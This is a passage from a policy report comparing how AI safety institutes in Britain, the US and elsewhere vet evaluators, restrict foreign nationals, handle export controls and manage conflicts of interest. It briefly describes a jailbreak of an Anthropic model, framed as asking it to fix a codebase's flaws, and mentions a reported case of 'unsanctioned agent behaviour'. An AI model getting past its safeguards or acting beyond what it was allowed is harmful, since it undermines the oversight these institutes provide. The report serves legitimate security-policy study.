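The adverts cannot show how many evaluators are in that position, because they set only the minimum vetting at the time of hiring, and the government can vet people later if their duties change. Anyone at AISI with regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material needs SC under the general rules, even if the advert for their job did not mention it. That rule probably covers staff who work closely with the intelligence agencies, but it would not automatically cover someone whose most sensitive knowledge came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

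UK AISI asks more of its research leaders. Its 2026 *Workstream Lead* advert sought people to lead teams in areas such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control of AI systems. The post requires SC, and continued employment depends on "earning and maintaining" it, which suggests that a new leader could start work before being cleared. The Cabinet Office allows such conditional appointments after a risk assessment.

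The security section of the same advert mentions only a criminal record check and BPSS. The SC requirement appears in the job description, so a comparison based only on security sections would miss it.

UK AISI's *Director AISI* advert, published in June 2026, similarly required SC before appointment to the institute's most senior policy post. The Director leads about 200 staff with the Chief Research Officer and handles relations with the national security agencies, including on "highly sensitive issues". SC looks low for that job, since it allows only occasional and supervised access to TOP SECRET material. The government may put the successful candidate through DV afterwards, or choose someone who already has it, but it did not make DV a condition of applying.

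Both leadership adverts also restrict nationality, while AISI says it can hire almost any nationality for technical roles. So the institute's rules are tighter for the people who manage the research than for many of those who carry it out.

AISI's recruits are also checked against a Cabinet Office register of civil servants who were dismissed for internal fraud, or would have been if they had not resigned. People on it cannot return to the civil service for five years. The register helps to exclude known offenders but is unlikely to affect many AI researchers, because most have presumably never worked for the government.

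### Recruiting without open competition

AISI competes for staff with companies that hire very quickly. The civil service normally has to advertise its jobs and choose the best candidate through fair and open competition, which takes time. In 2024 AISI raised this with the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the rule.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* describes what the Commission agreed with DSIT. DSIT argued that AISI had to be set up quickly and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government. According to the Commission, leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act allows the Commission to exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it.

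The Commission tried out "Class Approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people without the Commission considering each appointment separately. The approvals set limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates had to go through technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI had to report regularly to the Commission. After the trial went well, the Commission increased the number of exemptions DSIT could use and has since extended the approach to other organisations. It publishes the exemptions it approves for senior posts, at Pay Band 2 and above.

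The agreement relaxes the rules on competition but leaves the security rules unchanged. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) still applies because it covers everyone with access to government assets. The behavioural interviews may help AISI judge someone's character, but they are used to select good colleagues, and the interviewers cannot search MI5's records.

The pressure for speed can still affect security. A candidate who expects to start within a week is unlikely to wait months for a clearance. The simplest solution is to hire on BPSS and start vetting afterwards for posts that need it. The Commission does not say that AISI does this, but the standard adverts allow it and the terms for research leaders seem to be written with it in mind. Until vetting is complete, an institute that hires this way depends on limiting what the new recruit can see.

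These exemptions are meant to bring in specialists for a fixed period, so the route adds to the institute's short-term staff.

### The United States

The clearest evidence on CAISI comes from its vacancy notices, two of which set much stricter requirements than AISI's standard terms. One, for a biologist to lead evaluations of whether language models could help with chemical and biological weapons, required US citizenship and a current TS/SCI clearance. TS/SCI means Top Secret with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence that the government restricts to people with specific approval. The closest British equivalent is DV. The other notice, for a senior specialist in offensive cyber operations, also required a current TS/SCI clearance, as CAISI wanted someone who could connect its tests with the tactics of real adversaries.

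In the biology notice, CAISI said the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". Although CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluations, an evaluator may need to know what the intelligence agencies know about weapons programmes to judge whether a model's answer would help one. CAISI says it works closely with the intelligence community, and the clearance requirement probably reflects this work more than a concern for the developers' secrets.

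CAISI asked for people with a current clearance, which limits the field mostly to those from the armed forces, intelligence agencies, defence contractors and other parts of government. In Britain, the Cabinet Office says departments should not expect applicants to have a clearance already, except for short-term posts that they must fill urgently. The American approach avoids a long wait before someone can start, but it rules out most AI researchers, who have never needed a clearance.

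CAISI also recruits from that wider group. In December 2025, it advertised for an AI research scientist in Washington or San Francisco, with a salary of up to $195,200. The job required US citizenship, whereas AISI can sponsor visas for its technical staff.

The biology notice also required the recruit to be "suitable for Federal employment". Federal agencies judge suitability from a background investigation into a person's character and conduct, and the depth of the investigation depends on the post. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators review roughly ten years of the applicant's life and interview people who know them. The notice also required drug testing and a confidential financial disclosure form, which ethics officials use to look for conflicts of interest.

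Like AISI, CAISI can shorten the hiring process. It has used direct-hire authority to recruit cyber specialists and for a post evaluating biological AI models. Federal agencies can use this authority when there is a severe shortage of candidates. Direct hiring reduces the competition for a post but does not replace the background investigation.

Not everyone who works with CAISI is hired through these notices. Its recruitment page also mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profit organisations, but doesn't set out the checks for either group. Guest researchers are not federal employees, so we can't infer their checks from the conditions in a job notice. Detailees, who are officials on loan from another agency, stay on their home agency's payroll, and CAISI presumably relies on that agency's checks. The same applies to evaluators who take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.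 A single CAISI test could therefore involve people who have passed quite different checks.

### The EU and the other institutes

In Britain, AISI's job adverts show which posts need a clearance. Other governments also have clearance systems, but their existence shows only what those governments could ask of their evaluators, not which posts need a clearance.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose staff need a clearance to see information classified CONFIDENTIEL UE or higher. The authorities of the person's own country carry out the investigation. The EU's AI Act also sets up a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate models. Under Article 68, panel members must have relevant expertise, be independent of any AI provider and be able to work diligently and objectively. They must also keep what they learn confidential and publish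 a declaration of interests. These conditions guard well against conflicts of interest but don't include a background check.

Japan's institute operates within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. A law on economic security information came into force in May 2025, extending clearances beyond the defence, diplomatic and counter-terrorism secrets that an earlier law covered. With the person's consent, the government checks their links to espionage or terrorism, criminal record, past mishandling of information, drug and alcohol use, mental health and finances. The clearance lasts up to ten years and is open to company employees as well as officials. It covers only information that the government has designated, mainly on critical infrastructure and supply chains, so an evaluator who sees only a developer's secrets may not need it.

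Canada's institute, also called CAISI, is part of the federal industry department. Federal employees need at least "reliability status", based on checks of their background and criminal record. Secret and Top Secret clearances add an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. The institute also funds university researchers through CIFAR, a research charity, but a grant does not make them federal employees.

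Australia's institute is also part of the federal industry department. Australia has one central vetting agency and several levels of clearance, from Baseline up to Top Secret. Applicants must normally be citizens, although the sponsoring department can seek a waiver. An evaluator at the Australian institute who needed a clearance would therefore face a stricter nationality rule than an evaluator at the British institute.

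Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University, so its researchers work for a university. Civil service rules do not automatically apply to them, and the university's own checks and contracts matter more.

South Korea placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research organisation. Its staff are also outside the ordinary civil service. Both the Singaporean and Korean arrangements make it easier to hire researchers, but assessing the security checks requires looking at the host organisation as well as national law.

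### Checks after hiring

A clearance is only a snapshot, as the British guidance says repeatedly, and most known insiders turn after they join.

Anyone with a British clearance at CTC or above must report certain life changes. These include a new partner, a divorce, a change of nationality and involvement with the police, according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance for clearance holders, updated in February 2026. People with SC or DV must also report big changes in their finances, such as bankruptcy or a large inheritance, and DV holders must report a new lodger or housemate. Staff should also raise conflicts of interest, including personal relationships that might be at odds with their work.

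These duties depend on people being honest. Linwei Ding did not tell Google about his two Chinese companies, and a clearance holder in the same position could also keep quiet. Managers partly make up for this, as they are asked to watch for careless or inappropriate behaviour and report it to the local security team. People with DV or Enhanced SC complete a security appraisal with their manager every year, and a department can suspend the clearance of anyone who does not. Departments may extend the appraisal to SC and CTC in exceptional cases, so a research leader at AISI with SC would not normally have a formal annual security appraisal.

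Formal reviews are much less frequent, every ten years for CTC and SC and every seven for DV. A department can set a shorter period or review a clearance at any time if it has concerns. In 2023, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned of "increased risk" from DV holders whose reviews were overdue, although the Institute for Government says performance has since improved. AISI is only a few years old, and many of its staff will probably leave before any review is due.

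Staff with only BPSS are outside this system. They have no clearance to renew or lose, and the duty to report a change in circumstances begins at CTC. If an AISI evaluator on BPSS built up large debts or began a relationship with a foreign official, the vetting rules would not require them to tell anyone. The government also never checks MI5's records on staff on BPSS. These staff must still follow the Civil Service Code and AISI's own security rules, and their managers should report concerns about them.

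The American system monitors people with clearances more closely. Automated checks of their criminal, financial and other records now run continuously, whereas the government used to rely on a new investigation every five or ten years. CAISI's lead biologist also faces random drug tests. This monitoring is tied to the clearance, so it gives less protection in posts that do not need one.

The institute has to control what staff see from day to day, because clearances do not. AISI uses named access lists and code names, a form of compartmentation that limits what any one person can give away. Records of who opened which file would help investigators after a leak, as Google's upload records helped convict Ding. Neither measure depends on the person's clearance, so AISI can apply both to staff who have passed only BPSS.

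The table compares the posts with published conditions, along with the checks that continue after hiring.

| Post | Security check | Other conditions | After hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber team | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Open in principle to any nationality | Civil Service Code and AISI's own rules, unless later vetted |
| AISI agent controls researcher | BPSS; CTC eligibility preferred | Open in principle to any nationality | Civil Service Code and AISI's own rules, unless later vetted |
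| AISI research leader | BPSS, with SC as a condition of staying in the job | Civil service nationality rules; no visa sponsorship | Duty to report changes; review within 10 years |
| AISI Director | SC before appointment | Civil service nationality rules | Duty to report changes; review within 10 years |
| CAISI lead biologist | Current TS/SCI | US citizenship; financial disclosure | Continuous record checks; random drug tests |
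| CAISI senior cyber specialist | Current TS/SCI | US citizenship, as a normal condition of the clearance | Continuous record checks |
| EU scientific panel member | None among the AI Act's selection conditions | Independence from AI providers; public declaration of interests | Duty of confidentiality |

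## Can foreign nationals work at an institute and use its models?

Foreign researchers can join AISI and test unreleased models, but the CAISI jobs with published nationality terms are open only to US citizens. But a job at an institute does not guarantee access to the models. AISI mostly tests American models, and the US government twice restricted foreign access to them in 2026, through an export order in June and a request to developers in September.

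### Whom AISI can employ

AISI can hire people of "almost all nationalities" for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but it does not name the exceptions. An American has led its red team.

Non-technical staff, such as policy officers, must meet the civil service nationality rules. Commonwealth citizens, people with indefinite leave to remain (permanent residence) or EU settled status, and some others qualify. An Indian citizen with the right to work in Britain could therefore take a policy job at AISI, while an American would normally need permanent residence first. These are general rules about who may work for the British state, and they are a poor guide to security risk, since Britain shares far more intelligence with the United States than with India.

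Opening technical jobs to foreign nationals limits vetting, because people new to Britain usually have not lived there long enough for any check beyond BPSS. AISI also offers "occasional remote work abroad" but does not say whether this applies to staff who handle unreleased models.

### CAISI and NIST's guest researchers

CAISI does not require a clearance for every evaluation job. Its notice for a specialist in biological AI models lists a drug test, a financial disclosure form and suitability for federal employment, but no clearance requirement. CAISI seems more likely to require citizenship. A job site's copy of NIST's notice for an *AI Standards Architect*, a CAISI post drafting technical guidelines, has the labels "U.S. Citizen Only" and "No H1B" (H-1B is the main American visa for skilled workers). The site may have added these labels itself, but they match CAISI's notice for an AI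 research scientist, which required citizenship.

Foreign researchers may also be able to work at CAISI as guest researchers, an arrangement it lists among the ways to work with it. Its parent agency, NIST, depends heavily on visiting associates, who work there without being on its staff. It has more than 4,100 of them, compared with about 3,400 employees at its two main campuses. NIST researchers estimate that several hundred of these employees and associates are not US citizens.

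In early 2026 NIST moved to restrict foreign researchers. Boulder Reporting Lab's *At Boulder's NIST, three-year cap on international researchers sparks fears* (2026) first reported, on 12 February, that international graduate students and postdoctoral researchers could stay no longer than three years and that NIST's leadership would review the agreements that gave them access to laboratories. Students had previously been able to stay for a whole PhD, which takes five to seven years in the sciences.

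Researchers interviewed for Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026) said that a laboratory director had confirmed the limit at a staff meeting, and that it counted time people had already spent at NIST. They expected reviews in an order set by country:

- China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela in late March
- "medium-risk" countries in the autumn
- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK by the end of the year

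They also understood that the limit covered green card holders, who are permanent residents. That would be stricter than US export law, which treats permanent residents like citizens.

NIST's managers told staff about the policy only in conversation. On 17 February the agency told journalists that it had not finalised the new criteria, according to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026). On 6 March the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, emailed staff that there was "no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country" and no cap on how long they could stay. He added that NIST was still reviewing its research security rules. But managers had already shortened some people's agreements, and Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) found that they had not restored the original dates by mid-March. Arvind Raman succeeded Burkhardt on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *Arvind Raman Begins as NIST Director*.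 At his Senate hearing, Raman had promised access to "the best talent" along with safeguards for research security.

CAISI is part of NIST, so these reviews would presumably apply to a foreign guest researcher at CAISI. But the reports describe laboratories in Boulder and Maryland, mostly in physics, while CAISI's offices are in Washington and San Francisco. Nothing in the reports suggests that CAISI lost anyone.

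NIST already had a way to assess people individually. The November 2025 revision of NIST's *Safeguarding International Science* added a matrix for rating risk. Ties to universities or military bodies in seven "foreign countries of concern" (the six in the first group above, plus Syria) are signs of high risk. NIST's *Research Security General Operations Checklist* also covers foreign talent recruitment programmes, patents, venture capital, travel and the sensitivity of the position. Under NIST's *Risk Determination and Mitigation*, low-risk applicants get training on threats, medium-risk applicants may have to give up a conflicting interest or work under monitoring, and NIST rejects or reassigns high-risk applicants. This system assesses people by what they have done and whom they have worked with, whereas a three-year cap treats a Canadian with no military ties the same as a former employee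 of a Chinese defence university.

Berkeley Lab, one of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, combines the two approaches. Since 1 September 2026 it has processed every foreign visitor through a programme it previously used only for people from countries on a "sensitive" list. The host submits a request with the visitor's CV and visa. Only visitors from listed countries need the department's approval before they arrive.

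### What is a deemed export?

Under US export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An American company could therefore need a licence before it shows a controlled design to a French engineer on its own staff. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the need for a licence depends on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and what they will do with it. Training someone or giving them access can count as a release.

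Universities avoid most of this through an exemption for fundamental research. To qualify, researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted secrecy conditions for national security or commercial reasons. A testing institute would struggle to meet these conditions because it studies companies' unreleased products, and AISI keeps much of its work private.

Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) argues that a frontier model's answer can sometimes be controlled technology under export control law, even if the government has placed no controls on the model itself. If so, a foreign evaluator at an American institute who tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks could receive a deemed export just by getting a good answer. The article gives no example of the government enforcing the law this way against an evaluator.

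### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It offered Fable to the public with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, only to trusted partners. In the weeks before the launch, AISI, the US government and private testers had tried to get past Fable's safeguards.

That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person, including one in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's foreign staff. Export controls had not previously been applied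 to a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review (2026) and Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026).

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company believed that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, said this exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find.

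Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

While Anthropic negotiated, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), OpenAI had been discussing that release with officials since before the Anthropic order, so the request was not simply a reaction to the order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

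The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access. According to a headline carried with IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the settlement resulted from tighter safeguards and an offer of wider early access for the US government. It covered only those two models, so the government could issue a similar order for another.

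It is unclear what AISI did in the 18 days between the letter and its withdrawal. Anthropic's statement mentions AISI's work before the launch but not whether AISI could continue. As written, the order applied to an agency in London, and there is no public sign that AISI got a licence. AISI later published a blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" involving Mythos 5, but it could have tested the model before 12 June or after 30 June. IT Pro says that AISI received Mythos 5 "when it first launched in April", but Anthropic released only a preview of Mythos that month.

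### What the order would mean for a mixed team

An AISI team in London might have a British, an American and an Indian evaluator. Under an order like the one in June, the British and Indian evaluators would need a licence because they are foreign persons. Whether the American needed one would depend on the wording. Anthropic described a ban on access by foreign nationals, which would not affect an American. Homeland Security News Wire describes a licence requirement for every destination in the world, which would apply to a model used from London regardless of the user's nationality. A cautious developer would probably suspend access for the whole team.

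The Commerce Department could give AISI a licence for its British staff alone, but US rules can also treat a release to someone from a third country as a further export. The team would then have to keep its Indian member away from the model. Blocking that person's login would not be enough, because National Law Review warns that foreign staff may reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or automated agents that send requests to it. AISI's automated attacks also allow indirect access, since anyone who can start the attack program can use the model. If export controls also covered the model's answers, even a shared folder of transcripts could be a problem.

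AISI could sort its staff by nationality faster than Anthropic could sort its customers, because it has far fewer people and has already checked their right to work in Britain. But this would help little, since most of its staff are presumably not American. CAISI could carry on almost as normal if its staff are US citizens, although it would have to exclude any foreign guest researchers. An 18-day interruption could also take up all of the one or two weeks that AISI needs for a lighter test before release.

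The order may also have weakened testing. A jailbreak apparently prompted the order, and AISI's red team finds and assesses jailbreaks. While the order was in force, the American government could not easily ask the British team to check whether the jailbreak was serious.

### Government help with vetting

A week before the letter to Anthropic, the administration had taken a different approach to the same people. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect the most advanced models. The help the agencies may offer includes "assisting with personnel vetting".

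Vetting help from government agencies could be valuable because an employer can check a CV but cannot search intelligence files. An agency might know that an applicant's former laboratory works for a foreign army, or that an intelligence service has approached their colleagues. Homeland Security News Wire argues that such help would let foreign employees keep working on frontier models, and calls for the government to publish a clear framework for vetting them according to risk.

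The memorandum is about companies, and Homeland Security News Wire's list of agencies does not include the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. The memorandum could still affect the testing institutes indirectly. A developer whose own staff have passed government-assisted checks might reasonably ask whether AISI's evaluators have passed similar ones, and some of them may have only BPSS.

Vetting did not protect anyone from the June order, since even a foreign Anthropic employee with a clean record lost access. According to Homeland Security News Wire, The Information reported that even before the jailbreak came up, officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but that industry opposition kept the idea out of the June executive order on AI.

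### American testers first

By August the White House was also influencing which organisations got early access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing a CNBC report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of their restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

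When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave the model only to a set of American organisations. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico story, reports that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had the model, so AISI did not have it either.

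Later that month, the White House asked that American agencies review new models before AISI does. According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, said that a British official had confirmed the request. ITPro linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September.

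A senior American official called this the policy for every new frontier model, yet only weeks earlier AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American agencies may have reviewed Astra first, which would fit the policy. If they did not, the policy was newer or less consistently applied than the official suggested.

The official cited nationality and jurisdiction, not AISI's vetting. Anthropic itself did not explain why it left AISI out, so private doubts about staff may have played a part. But even if every evaluator had gone through Developed Vetting, AISI would still have been a foreign agency. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier AI.

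Britain regained its access through diplomacy. NDTV Profit, citing the Telegraph, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied for the change. It also says he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. On 12 October Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1.

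The June order depended on people's location and citizenship, while the September request depended on which government's institute they worked for. The table shows how each would apply to five evaluators, based on published descriptions because the government has not released the full terms of either.

| Evaluator | Licence needed in June? | Could test before the US review finished in September? |
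|---|---|---|
| British, at AISI in London | Yes | No |
| American, at AISI in London | Probably, because of the location | No |
| British guest researcher, at CAISI | Yes | Probably |
| Permanent US resident, at CAISI | Probably not, unless the order covered all foreign nationals | Probably |
| American, at CAISI | No | Yes |

### Staff exchanges between institutes

The British and American governments agreed in April 2024 that their institutes would work together and explore exchanging staff. It is unclear whether any exchanges followed. AISI's careers page mentions secondments, in which people work at one organisation while still employed by another, but not where the secondees come from.

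A British evaluator sent to CAISI would be a foreign person in the United States, so giving them controlled information during a test could be a deemed export. As a guest researcher, they would also have to go through whatever review NIST settles on. They could not do a job that required an American TS/SCI clearance unless the two governments arranged an equivalent.

An American sent to AISI would face fewer obstacles to starting work, since AISI can take almost any nationality in technical roles. But the visitor would lack the British residence needed for the fuller checks, so AISI would probably have to rely on vetting that the American government had already done. The visitor would also be using American models from London, where an order like the one in June could cut off access.

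The institutes can cooperate without exchanging staff by running tests separately and comparing results. This would have avoided the nationality problem at CAISI, but not the June order's limits on AISI. Separate testing loses some of the benefit of an exchange, because a visiting colleague can explain how a test works, including the parts nobody wrote down. Exchanges spread that knowledge to more people, so they also increase insider risk.

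### Nationality or individual checks?

An employer usually knows its employees' citizenship, so it can apply a nationality rule the same day, whereas a thorough background check can take months. The rule requires no judgement about character, and applicants cannot talk their way past it. It may also reflect a real risk, since a foreign intelligence service can pressure an employee's relatives who still live under its control. Officials may also be unable to check a newcomer's past if the country holding the records will not cooperate.

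Acting quickly can be useful to a government that thinks it has found a dangerous flaw, and the June order stopped foreign use of two models with a letter sent on a Friday evening. But the rule is crude. The order cut off AISI's staff and Anthropic's own engineers along with hostile states, and American customers lost the models too because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

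A nationality rule would not stop a citizen from taking test results to a competitor or losing them through carelessness. Checks on the individual can pick up more relevant warning signs that nationality does not reveal. NIST's checklist covers talent programmes and conflicting commitments, both of which featured in Linwei Ding's case. But a check before Google hired Ding would probably have found neither, so individual checks need to continue after hiring.

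Broad restrictions also drive out people an agency needs. Physics Today reported that some NIST group leaders were losing eight or more team members. One senior scientist said managers had suggested that groups recruit a US citizen, have a foreign colleague train the recruit, "and then get rid of the foreigner". The affected staff were mostly physicists and engineers, but AI evaluators are at least as scarce, so a testing institute would lose skills it could not quickly replace.

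Digital Science (2026) provides some evidence on how common risky foreign ties are. It examined more than three million publications from US federally funded research between 2016 and 2025. Only 2% of researchers were affiliated with both an American institution and an entity on a government watch list in the same year. Among researchers who had both kinds of affiliation at any point, not necessarily in the same year, 48.2% held the American one for two years or less. Their earlier ties can go unrecorded, because visiting researchers normally list their American host as their affiliation.

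Digital Science recommends screening all researchers consistently, monitoring them according to the sensitivity of their work and delaying their start where necessary. The study is not evidence of leaks, since an affiliation does not show wrongdoing. Digital Science also sells research data, so it has an interest in more screening. The finding on short stays should still concern testing institutes, which recruit people for short periods. A three-year cap could increase the risk by repeatedly replacing long-serving colleagues with newcomers whom managers barely know.

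Nationality is most useful for deciding whom to check first, or as an emergency restriction lasting a few days. Individual checks are a better permanent system, provided that an institute carries them out. AISI does not filter evaluators by nationality, but its individual checks on technical hires are weak, since a recruit from abroad can start on BPSS alone. AISI could keep its open hiring and still reduce the risk by giving such recruits less access until it has completed fuller checks.

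## How do institutes handle staff who come from AI companies?

Security vetting mainly checks for foreign ties, money problems and a criminal record. A previous job at OpenAI or Anthropic is not one of these, and it may be the reason an institute hires someone. CAISI says it wants software engineers, AI research engineers and AI research scientists, and many people with the right skills learned them at the companies whose models it tests. The job is usually listed on the applicant's CV, so the institute's task is to decide what the person may work on. That decision depends more on conflict-of-interest rules than on vetting.

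### Three routes from a company to an institute

Staff who join an institute from an AI company know that company's unreleased research and the weak points of its safeguards, and they normally still owe it confidentiality. At the institute they learn similar things about the company's rivals. An engineer who moved from Anthropic to AISI might spend her first month attacking an OpenAI model and reading about its filters. Her former colleagues would find that knowledge useful, and she may want to work with them again. When Anthropic's next model arrives, she may accept explanations from the company's engineers too readily because she knows and trusts them. Other people join an institute after losing faith in their employer's approach to safety, and they may be biased against that company.

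A secondee works at the institute while a company still employs them, and often still pays them. They expect to return to a manager who will decide their next promotion. Secondees can do damage without leaking anything on purpose, because they go back to building models remembering how a competitor's safeguards failed. They also know the institute's test methods, which would help their employer prepare for the next round of testing.

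Advisers and chairs usually work part-time and may never see a transcript, but they attend briefings and can influence which models the institute tests and how it presents the results. Many are investors, and a test result can change what their shares are worth. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, apparently because of a jailbreak, an official with Anthropic shares stood to lose money, while one with shares in a competitor might have gained. Former employees who kept their shares have the same conflict of interest. Britain and the United States forbid trading listed shares on inside information, but an official can protect an investment without trading, for example by playing down a bad result.

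| Route | Paid by | Secrets most at risk | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former employee, hired outright | The institute | Rivals' models, and the old employer's confidential research | For or against the old employer |
| Secondee | Often the company | Rivals' models and the institute's tests | Towards the company they will return to |
| Adviser or chair with investments | The government, or nobody | Overall results and release plans | Towards companies they own shares in |

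### The American conflict rules

The main American rule is a criminal statute, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. A federal employee commits an offence by taking part "personally and substantially" in a government matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of their spouse, minor children, outside employer, and any organisation with which they are negotiating for a job also count. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the offence was wilful.

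The statute applies to "particular" matters, which focus on specific parties or an identifiable group, if they would directly and predictably affect the person's interest. Testing a named company's unreleased model would probably qualify, but advising on AI policy in general might not. Giving advice counts as taking part, so a team leader with shares in a developer could not avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to someone else.

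The simplest solution is recusal, meaning the employee stays out of the matter. Employees can also work on a matter while holding up to $15,000 of shares in listed companies that are parties to it. An evaluator with a few Alphabet shares could test Google's Gemini, but the exemption does not cover shares in private companies. Otherwise, employees can sell their shares, and the government can let them defer the capital gains tax if ethics officials require the sale. But employees of private companies can often sell only when the company allows it, so a new recruit from a private AI developer might have to keep the shares for months and be recused all that time.

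The last option is a waiver. After the employee fully discloses the interest, the official who appointed them can decide in writing that it is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of their work. The test is looser for some advisory committee members, and the official decides whether the government's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until 2026, received ethics waivers that let him keep many technology investments. KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story, reports that he sold holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and his venture capital firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked an objective analysis.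 Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in investments at great personal cost, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. He never worked at CAISI, but section 208 applies to its staff in the same way.

Section 208 does not cover a former employee who has sold all their shares and has no arrangement to return, even if they still feel loyal to the company. A separate ethics regulation partly covers this case. For a year after leaving a company, a federal employee should not work on a matter involving that company as a party if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless their agency authorises it. The period is usually two years if the company gave them a special leaving payment of more than $10,000. Breaking this rule is a disciplinary matter, not a crime.

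The same person's conduct can be acceptable under criminal law but not under the non-criminal ethics rules. ProPublica's *Trump Official Who Wants Data Centers on Public Lands* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum holds between $18.1 million and $64.4 million in AI companies, according to an advocacy group's analysis, while leading the government's effort to build AI infrastructure. Ethics specialists told ProPublica that this appeared acceptable under the criminal statute, which sets a high burden of proof. But Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, said the non-criminal rules require officials to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and she thought this applied to Burgum's support for data centres. His department said he had met his ethics obligations.

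### Borrowing staff from American companies

A 2002 law let federal agencies exchange information technology staff with companies, which could keep paying the employees they sent. That authority expired in 2007, but the Defense Department has a similar program. Like the 2002 law, it bars borrowed employees from seeing trade secrets and other non-public information of commercial value to the company that sent them. Under the same rules, an OpenAI engineer posted to CAISI could not see an unreleased Anthropic model, its safeguards or its launch date, which would exclude the engineer from much of the center's most sensitive work.

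The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations, but not from ordinary companies. Guest researchers, some of whom come to NIST from industry, are not federal employees, so section 208 does not apply to them in the ordinary way. If an AI company sent one to CAISI, NIST, the company and the researcher would have to set the conflict-of-interest restrictions in their agreement.

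In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, launched Tech Force, a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for terms of up to two years. Large technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, signed up as partners. They can put forward experienced managers, who take leave from the company and become federal employees on federal pay. According to reports at the launch, these managers could keep their company shares.

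Keeping shares is not itself an offence, but it limits the work someone can do. A manager on leave from Google could not help test Gemini without a waiver, and selling the shares would not solve this because the manager would still have a job to return to. The manager might also be barred from testing OpenAI's models if the results could directly affect Google. These limits would hardly matter at an agency replacing its payment software, but at CAISI they would restrict most of the work for which a manager from an AI developer would be useful.

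Companies can also influence testing without sending staff to an institute. CAISI says it works with experts from the AI industry, among others, to improve its measurement methods. This may make the tests better, but it also gives developers some idea of how the government will test their models.

### Rules in Britain, the EU and Japan

Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. The Civil Service Management Code requires civil servants to declare any business interests or shares that their official position could help them advance, including any they know their close family holds. They must then follow their department's instructions on whether to keep the interest, sell it or manage it in some other way. Someone who hides an interest can lose their job, but prosecutors would need evidence of another offence, such as bribery.

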